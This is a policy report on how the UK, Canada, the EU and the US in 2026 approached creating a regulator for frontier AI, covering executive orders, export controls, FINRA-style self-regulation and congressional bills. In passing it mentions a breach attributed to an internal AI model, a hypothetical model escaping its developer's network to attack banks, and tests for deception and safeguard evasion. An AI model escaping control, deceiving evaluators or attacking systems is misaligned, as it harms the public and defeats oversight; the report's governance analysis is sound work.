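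Britain has a reason to seek an international agreement first. The business committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could restrict their sales in Britain, but it would find it harder to inspect training runs abroad. An international agreement could reach further, but it would need American support. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The business committee had warned that the search for an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit, but he did not promise a regulator to enforce them.

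### Canada's commissioner

Canada came closer to creating a new official. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, but left the term to be defined in later regulations. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that would have defined the term and added duties for general-purpose systems.

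The bill allowed the minister responsible for the act, in practice the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, to name a senior official in his department as AI and Data Commissioner to help him administer and enforce the act. The minister could delegate any of his powers to the commissioner except the power to make regulations, but he did not have to delegate any, or even fill the post.

Under those powers, the minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit and told a company to stop using a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could have delegated these powers to the commissioner, but could also have taken them back, for example if the commissioner wanted to stop a system and the minister disagreed.

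Critics, including the University of Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa, objected that the commissioner would not be independent. The minister overseeing the post was also responsible for helping Canada's AI industry grow, so the bill recreated the conflict that had led the U.S. Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission. The government argued that the post would be separate from the department's other work and would build expertise in regulating AI. That separation could have protected the commissioner's daily work, but would not have helped in a dispute with the minister. The 2023 amendments would have given the commissioner more powers by statute but left the post in the department.

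The House of Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and sent it to its industry committee. The committee stalled on the privacy provisions in 2024 and never examined the AI part in detail. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills. Criticism of the commissioner may have slowed the bill, but prorogation would have ended it anyway.

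By the end of 2025, Canada had not created an equivalent of the proposed commissioner, who would have enforced rules on AI. It had published a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI in September 2023. In November 2024 it opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which does research and has no power over companies. After the April 2025 election, the new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first minister for AI. Solomon said he would not bring back the old bill as a whole and wanted to put more emphasis on AI's economic benefits.

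### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act in April 2021. The first version regulated particular uses of AI, such as in hiring software, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, so they could add such a chapter to the bill instead of starting a new one.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an AI Office that would be an independent body with its own legal personality and would mostly advise and coordinate national authorities. The office that the Commission set up in early 2024 has no separate legal identity. It is part of the Commission's digital policy department, but it carries out the binding powers that the final act gives the Commission over general-purpose models. Like Wiener in California, Europe gave up a separate body during negotiations, but it kept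 a staffed office with stronger powers than Parliament had proposed.

The act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law, unless the Parliament or the member states object. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

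If Heron's developer planned to sell the model in Europe and train it with 10^26 operations, the company would know in January that Heron would pass the threshold, and would have two weeks to notify the Commission. The AI Office could then demand documents. If these were not enough to judge whether the company was complying, the office could test Heron itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It could also require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

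The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Heron's developer had a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be about $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. But the act does not require a licence, so Heron would still go on sale in September unless officials acted first.

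The act also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. This is a serious gap in its coverage of loss of control. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was internal, so OpenAI could have argued that the act did not cover it.

In July 2025, before the Office could fine anyone, the Commission published a code of practice that independent experts had drafted with the Office's support. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that refuse must still obey the act and show in another way that they comply.

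Any frontier regulator would have to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it. In guidelines published the same month, the Commission said this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original model did. This rule is easy to apply, but a modification that uses far less computation can remove a model's safeguards.

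Staffing may limit the EU AI Office more than its legal powers do. When the European Commission announced the Office's structure in 2024, only one of its five units was for AI safety, so only some of its more than 125 staff can test a frontier model. A scientific panel of independent experts can warn the Office about dangerous models, which partly makes up for the shortage.

Critics also question the Office's independence. The Commission department that houses the Office promotes European AI, and the Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies the Office supervises are based. The Commission might hesitate to fine an American developer during a trade dispute. The Office has some protection from national politics because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, but it has much less protection from the Commission's goal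 of growing European industry.

### Which conditions set Europe apart?

Some likely explanations do not fit all three cases. Canada's bill failed even though the government introduced it before ChatGPT and planned to use an existing department rather than a separate agency. In Britain, Labour did not introduce its promised law even though it had a secure majority.

The European Union differed from Britain and Canada in three ways that favored regulation. Its legislators finished a binding law in the spring of 2024, before governments became more worried about overregulation in 2025. Its 27 member states might have supervised the same model in 27 different ways, so even people who disliked regulation had a reason to want a single supervisor. Its market of about 450 million people is also hard for developers to abandon, so it had less reason than Britain and Canada to fear that companies would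 release their models elsewhere.

Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered, or whether any caused the result. Europe had all of them, and it differs from the other two cases in many other ways. Finishing a law is also part of what counts as success here, so it can't fully explain that success.

New York's experience casts doubt on whether any of the three conditions was necessary. The state agreed to create its office in December 2025, after the political mood had changed, and it has a single government and a much smaller market than Europe's. Like the European Union, New York agreed to impose duties on developers and assigned an office to enforce them. But California imposed similar duties in the same year without creating a regulator, so agreement on duties doesn't guarantee agreement on a body to enforce them.

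## Why did the White House consider a regulator in 2026?

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a new regulator for frontier AI, four months after it had advised Congress not to create one. In those four months, a model that was unusually good at hacking had alarmed officials, and they had twice kept companies' newest models from the public without a settled procedure. The companies complained, and some of their leaders proposed an industry-funded body as a more predictable alternative. By October the White House had announced a voluntary accord and a task force instead.

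### From the March framework to the June order

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of recommendations published in March, advised Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The administration wanted existing agencies to oversee AI in their own fields, using industry-led standards, and wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress had followed all this advice, no public body would have had specific powers over how companies build frontier models. But the framework also recommended that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand these models and plan for their dangers, and the later change of course began in this area.

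In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system, according to Mint. White House staff spent months negotiating an executive order on government review of new models, and some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The draft, however, ruled out mandatory licensing. It would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, while some industry officials wanted 14 days (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)).

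President Trump scrapped the order in May. According to Mint's unnamed sources, his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, told others that the AI adviser David Sacks had persuaded him in a last-minute call. She and Bessent were caught off guard and unhappy. The disagreement seems to have been narrow, because within weeks Trump signed an order nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). BGR found two notable differences. Security officials now had 30 days of access for their review instead of 90, and the Secretary of Commerce had to be consulted.

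The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dates the order to 2 June, though some accounts give 1 June. Trump cited only his general authority as president, which is enough to direct federal agencies but not to impose duties on companies. He told the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". He gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing them.

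Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, wanted to give it to a few banks in August before releasing it to the public in September. Under the framework, the government could have had access to Heron from early July, because the 30 days are counted back from the first release to trusted partners, not the public release. Officials would also have helped to choose the banks. The developer could have refused all of this without breaking any law.

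The order's section on frontier models ended with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The disclaimer applied only to that section, and another clause preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The legal basis of the June restrictions

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls unprecedented. The letter reportedly followed a warning from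 an American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That regulation is a poor basis for a rule that also covered Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

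Both grounds had a more basic problem, which was that people who use a model over the internet receive only its answers, never the model itself. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated similar use of cloud software as outside export controls. It could argue that AI is different because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work, because the department exempts machine-readable code from its controls on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

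An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Three days later Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5. He withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal made a court ruling on the department's authority less likely. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

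The government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 but issued no legal order. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". By 8 July the administration had cleared a general release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

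The Center for American Progress calls this licensing because the administration was deciding what standard a model had to meet, who got early access and when the public could use it. The term fits Anthropic almost literally, since the letter required a licence. It fits OpenAI less well, because the company called its limited launch a short-term step and could legally have refused the administration's request. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so the request carried an obvious threat.

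### How FINRA works

By mid-July officials were privately admitting that a completely hands-off policy was untenable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They wanted to avoid both a government licensing agency and further improvised restrictions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, seemed to offer a model that avoided both.

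FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses the people who sell securities, watches daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

If a firm's brokers mislead their customers, FINRA can demand records, fine the firm and bar the brokers from the industry. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. FINRA is private, but its power over brokers depends on a federal law that requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong, so a firm usually can't escape by leaving.

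### The Hassabis and Bessent plans

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He suggests a standards body that would set capability benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model. The definition would depend on what a model can do rather than on how much computation was used to train it. Models below the benchmarks would be exempt, which would protect most start-ups and university laboratories.

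At first, companies would voluntarily give the body a model up to 30 days before release. It would test the model for abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later build its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

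Under the voluntary version, Heron's developer could submit the model in August, fail the tests and still release it in September. Failing under the compulsory version would keep Heron off the American market, which would make the scheme a release licence, although Hassabis does not use the term. Neither version would cover the staff trials in June. Hassabis published his plan two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack later traced to an internal OpenAI model, so he may not have had such a case in mind.

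Hassabis told Axios that his talks with the administration had been "very positive" and that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Sacks, a likely opponent, thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026).

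On 17 July Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped develop. An independent regulator would vet the safety of AI models and report to the SEC. The plan was meant to satisfy banks that feared AI-led cyberattacks and technology companies that wanted consistent treatment, and both industries would help set the standards. Wiles was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had sped up their work after a Chinese company released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and AI-related shares fell.

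The table compares the two plans with FINRA.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Bessent's plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A board with more public than industry members, supervised by the SEC | A board including independent technical experts and open-source representatives, under federal oversight | A body reporting to the SEC, with both banks and AI companies helping to set standards |
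| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly the AI industry | Undecided |
| Who tests | FINRA's own examiners | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories on security matters | A regulator would vet models, but the tests were undecided |
| Who enforces | FINRA, with appeals to the SEC | Nobody at first. Passing would later be compulsory, but he names no enforcer | Undecided |

The SEC seems an odd supervisor for AI, since it has no special knowledge of biological weapons or software flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies. It was probably chosen because, as Kahn points out, it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That authority concerns the securities industry, however, so without Congress the government could probably start a voluntary AI body but not force developers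 to obey it. Reporting to the SEC would not have protected the body from presidential pressure, now that the president can remove the members of most commissions.

### Objections to self-regulation

Critics say that FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also has the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". In the first year it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, so it is not neutral, but it is still a bad sign that FINRA did not use the power that year.

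An AI body would also depend on far fewer companies than FINRA, which has thousands of member firms. ARI objects to letting AI developers set their own standards at all. It says each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years.

In July, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three former officials and policy researchers, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, tried to fix the design. It compares industry funding with the system before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the credit-rating agencies that rated them. Under its proposal, AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but all the money for writing standards would come from other sources, and public-interest institutions would do the testing. Companies would also have to commit money and access to their models together for several years, so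 that a developer could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The access would include internal models, which Hassabis's review before release would miss.

These changes would remove much of the conflict of interest, but the result would no longer be self-regulation in FINRA's sense, because the industry would not write the rules. It would also be harder to set up. Part of the appeal of Hassabis's plan was that companies could start it quickly with their own money.

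Testing frontier models also creates a security problem that FINRA has never had, because the results, unlike a broker's records, could explain how to attack a power grid. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies, and that some of its findings would be sensitive for national security. They propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential reports to the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. If officials classified too much, the public could not judge whether the tests were any good.

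The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted that starting with a voluntary system was pragmatic, but he wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making the system compulsory. He seems right, because Hassabis would wait until the tests were "effective and robust" without saying who would decide that. If the companies had a say, they could delay indefinitely.

Kahn added that even a compulsory American standard would not cover a model a foreign government built for its own military, though a domestic agency would have the same limit. He still thought a body like FINRA might be the most this administration would accept.

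### What became of the plan

In August, the administration finished the voluntary framework required by the June order but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses any of Bessent's ideas. Several senators wrote to ask for details.

On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. Each company promised four layers of control. The first two are internal controls on models during training and use, and a team to check that those controls work, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The other two are an audit by an outside firm and a safety review by the company's board of directors, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking or entering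 technical systems in unintended ways, and to meet regularly to set standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. As with FINRA, the industry pays for the checks and writes the standards, but the accord has no supervising agency, common examiner or penalties. If an auditor found that Heron's test computers were badly isolated, the developer would still have kept its promise to be audited, and nobody would be responsible for making it fix the problem.

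Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, heads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that nothing released at the time gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

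The Force has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, according to Mint's *Trump’s big AI move*. Its report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it adopted a charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Clayton said afterwards that the group had agreed on a way to make sure companies carried out the accord (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). He did not say what would happen to a company that broke its promises.

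Public accounts don't establish whether the White House rejected Bessent's plan, absorbed it into the accord or left it pending. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, which counts against a regulator with compulsory powers. But Clayton has said that the Force will consider what Congress could do, and has pointed to how financial regulators, including the SEC, worked out risk models with the industry. In a 17 November report on a House bill that would make reviews mandatory, MeriTalk still described the administration's approach as voluntary. The White House most likely set the plan aside without formally rejecting it, in which case the Force could still revive the plan in its report.

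## Which regulator would the bills of 2026 create?

While the White House relied on voluntary promises, members of Congress drafted bills that would give the government binding powers over frontier developers. Most would give those powers to an existing department, usually Commerce. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. None of the bills had become law by early December, and all will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

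### From a testing centre to an under secretary

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. The draft made CAISI the lead administrator, under a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. CAISI would have kept writing voluntary guidance and testing models, but it would also have licensed the private verifiers that every large developer had to hire. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft counted a developer as large if it had at least $500 million in annual revenue and had trained a frontier model.

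Under this plan, officials would mostly have supervised the verifiers, which would have supervised the developers. Trahan's office considered the verifiers more agile than a federal regulator. Two technology trade groups supported the draft, but the co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including Representative Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

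Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more sponsors from each party. They kept the private verifiers but put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of the system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) never mentions CAISI. The president nominates most under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, but the Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint this one. That would fill the post faster, but nobody outside the administration would have to approve the choice.

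### What the Under Secretary could do

Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers would have to publish their frameworks and follow them. Through the minimum requirements, a federal official could rule out weak frameworks that California's law allows.

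The bill has three tiers, and the duties in each add to those below:

- Any company that trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The list of incidents includes loss of control, which the bill doesn't define.
- A "large" developer would also have to publish a framework, hire a yearly auditor and send the Under Secretary regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. This tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
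- A "very large" developer would also have to hire a licensed verifier. Here the figures are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no framework or verifier, even if it were training a model as capable as anyone's.

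The Under Secretary could raise the computing and money thresholds but not lower them. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider more efficient training methods, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Only Congress could extend the law to models trained with less computation. The power to raise thresholds is well suited to exempting companies that no longer pose a risk, but not to solving the problem that led advocates to ask for rulemaking.

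Large developers would also have to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. This resembles a licence, but the bill does not expressly allow the Under Secretary to refuse a complete statement. The fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is a small expense for a very large developer.

### What counts as safe enough

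Verifiers would assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate, which no state requires. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, would bring $40 billion in benefits but had a one percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so on a literal reading Heron would pass. Many people would reject a one percent chance of a disaster that size, whatever the profit. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by setting stricter requirements for frameworks.

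A verifier would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw the findings. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it planned to do about any weaknesses, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing the verifier access or failing to file these replies, but no fines for rejecting the verifier's advice.

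The Under Secretary could respond by ordering another assessment, but the bill allows a model to be stopped only once a catastrophe is imminent. A developer could therefore receive bad reports for years without breaking the law, which is the bill's most serious weakness as a design for a regulator. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification and supports the bill, wants officials to have tools to close gaps earlier.

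The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, but might learn of the failure only after a catastrophe.

### A post without an office

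The July bill creates the new post of Under Secretary only in its list of definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out how much work the holder would have. All the required regulations and reporting systems would be due within 180 days, and the Under Secretary would also receive developers' frameworks, audits and unredacted reports. Yet the bill authorises no money and grants no special hiring powers, although the June draft gave CAISI both. The registration fees would cover only registration costs.

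Congress could supply the missing staff through a different bill. The version of H.R. 9363 published by House Science Committee Republicans (2026) would require the Commerce Department to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days. But Congress could pass only one of the two bills. The FRONTIER Act alone would give the department powers without guaranteeing it a technical staff, while H.R. 9363 alone would give it the staff without those powers.

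On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision appears to provide for an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary. An assistant secretary normally ranks below an under secretary, so this looks like a demotion, but without the bill's text it isn't clear whether the new official would replace the Under Secretary or work for one.

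At the Commerce Department, an assistant secretary heads the telecommunications agency, while assistant secretaries at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, work for an under secretary. If Trahan has chosen to have an assistant secretary head an agency, the official would lose some rank but might gain an organisation. That would probably be better, because an under secretary with no budget could not review many safety frameworks. An official with either title could still be overruled by the Secretary or fired.

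### Other bills, other departments

Other proposals would put the power to stop a model somewhere else. The table compares them as they stood in early December.

| Proposal | Home | Main powers | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce, with a new Under Secretary | Set framework rules, license verifiers, receive reports | The Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophe is imminent | In committee, and Trahan is rewriting it |
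| American AI Security Act | Commerce, with testing by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Review models before release | The government, by making release depend on the NSA's recommendations | Introduced 10 November, in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Require a way to shut systems down, receive incident reports | The department, after consulting others | Introduced 23 July, in committee |
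| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, using outside evaluators | Ask a court to suspend a model | A federal judge | Pitched to legislators in October |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Adjust the compute threshold every year | Congress, through a pause in the law itself | Introduced in September |

The last of these, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the only one that would create a separate department. It would also reverse the usual order by making companies pause advanced development until the new regulator existed. Each month that Congress or the president took to set up the department would cost developers money instead of giving them more time without rules, and companies have more reason to fight this proposal than any of the others.

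Of the 2026 bills, the American AI Security Act comes closest to a release licence. The bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make developers give the NSA access to a model before its release or after a substantial modification, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30. Heron's developer would have to hand the model over by early July to be sure of releasing it on 1 September.

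A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Before 1962, drug companies could similarly start selling a new medicine if the Food and Drug Administration didn't object in time. The rule would protect AI companies from endless delay, but it would be dangerous if several developers submitted models in the same month and the NSA lacked the people to test them all.

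Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help but don't have the capacity or security clearances to replace a government review. This is a fair objection to the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers when the danger involves secret information, such as how a particular weapon works. But the NSA also looks for software flaws to exploit, so it would have its own use for a model that was good at finding them. The NSA could also rarely explain its recommendations in public.

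Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee have proposed a milder bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a board inside the federal cybersecurity agency to investigate major incidents, including attacks linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could recommend changes but not regulate anyone, and its members would have to vote before opening an investigation. After the Hugging Face breach, such a board might have examined the warnings of May, but it might have struggled to get the company's records unless Congress had given it the power to demand them.

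### One warning under three proposals

Suppose that on 1 June an outside evaluator concludes that Heron, which its developer is trying out on its own staff, could soon escape the company's network and attack several banks, causing billions of dollars of damage. This warning would have very different consequences under the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft.

If the evaluator were a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by 4 June. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before acting, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. If there were no time to hear from the company first, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that would take effect when the company received it. The bill covers internal use, so the order could end the staff trials.

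If the company received the order on 5 June, it would have until 15 June to request a hearing. The Secretary or a chosen official would hold the hearing, and a decision would be due within 30 days of the request. The government would have to share its information with the company and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. If the company made its request on the last day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, the decision would come on 15 July. The Secretary would then have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed on 20 July. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. If issued on 16 July, it would run until 14 October and prevent the September release.

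The company could not ask a judge to decide whether the Secretary had acted reasonably until after the final order, unless it claimed that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. It would have to sue in the federal district court in Washington, and the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. A company could therefore lose the use of its model for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and someone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

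These rules provide far more protection than Anthropic had in June, when Commerce sent it a private letter and held no hearing, but they do much less about a Secretary who ignores a warning. The bill sets no deadline for answering the verifier. Congress would hear about orders the Secretary issued, but not automatically about referrals that led to no order. State attorneys general who had asked for copies would know about those referrals but could not order a halt. Since the Secretary's department also promotes American business, requiring a written answer within a few days would be useful.

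The AI Kill Switch Act would probably do nothing about the June warning, because Heron would not yet be on sale. If Heron were on sale, met the bill's revenue test as a new version of an older system, and attacked a bank on 1 October, the company would have until 16 October to tell the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast describes a duty to report incidents, not warnings, so the evaluator's conclusion might never reach the department. A company could presumably challenge a shutdown order in court under the general law on agency decisions.

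Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would take the evaluator's evidence to a federal judge. The thresholds for harm are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but the government would have to persuade someone outside the administration before stopping the model, rather than afterwards. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day if necessary, but this would be harder if the evidence was a long technical report that the company disputed. The company could then appeal as usual. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement after its experience in June, though it would protect its competitors equally.

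The FRONTIER Act is the fastest of the three for a danger that might spread within hours. Its main fault is the long wait for a judge, which Congress could shorten while keeping the immediate order.

### Could officials avoid the new procedure?

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction imposed another way. This comes close to Beier and MacCarthy's condition for licensing, that a new system should replace improvised restrictions instead of adding to them.

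The protection depends on the government's reasons. A future Secretary could use export controls again, as in June, and say the concern was ordinary espionage, not an imminent catastrophe. The company would have to prove that concern about a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason, which is hard without the government's internal messages. Congress could close this gap by also limiting the use of export controls on access to models, but it would then have to decide how officials should deal with real foreign threats.

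### Why the dispute over state law matters

The main obstacle to the FRONTIER Act has been preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, more than the choice of regulator. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the conservative Republican Chip Roy calling federal preemption a "non-starter". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft.

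The July bill is narrower. It would block only state laws that require developers to undergo outside audits, report incidents or disclose catastrophic risks, leaving states free to protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. At a Washington panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His criticism fits the June draft, but the July bill has no expiry date and would block these state laws permanently.

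States have given the work in those three areas to their own officials. The July bill could leave New York's new office, for example, with little to do. In return, state attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law. But states could not write stricter rules if the Under Secretary's were weak. Because federal law would set the maximum, the system would depend on one appointee in the Commerce Department, so critics have good reason to insist on a stronger and better-funded regulator.

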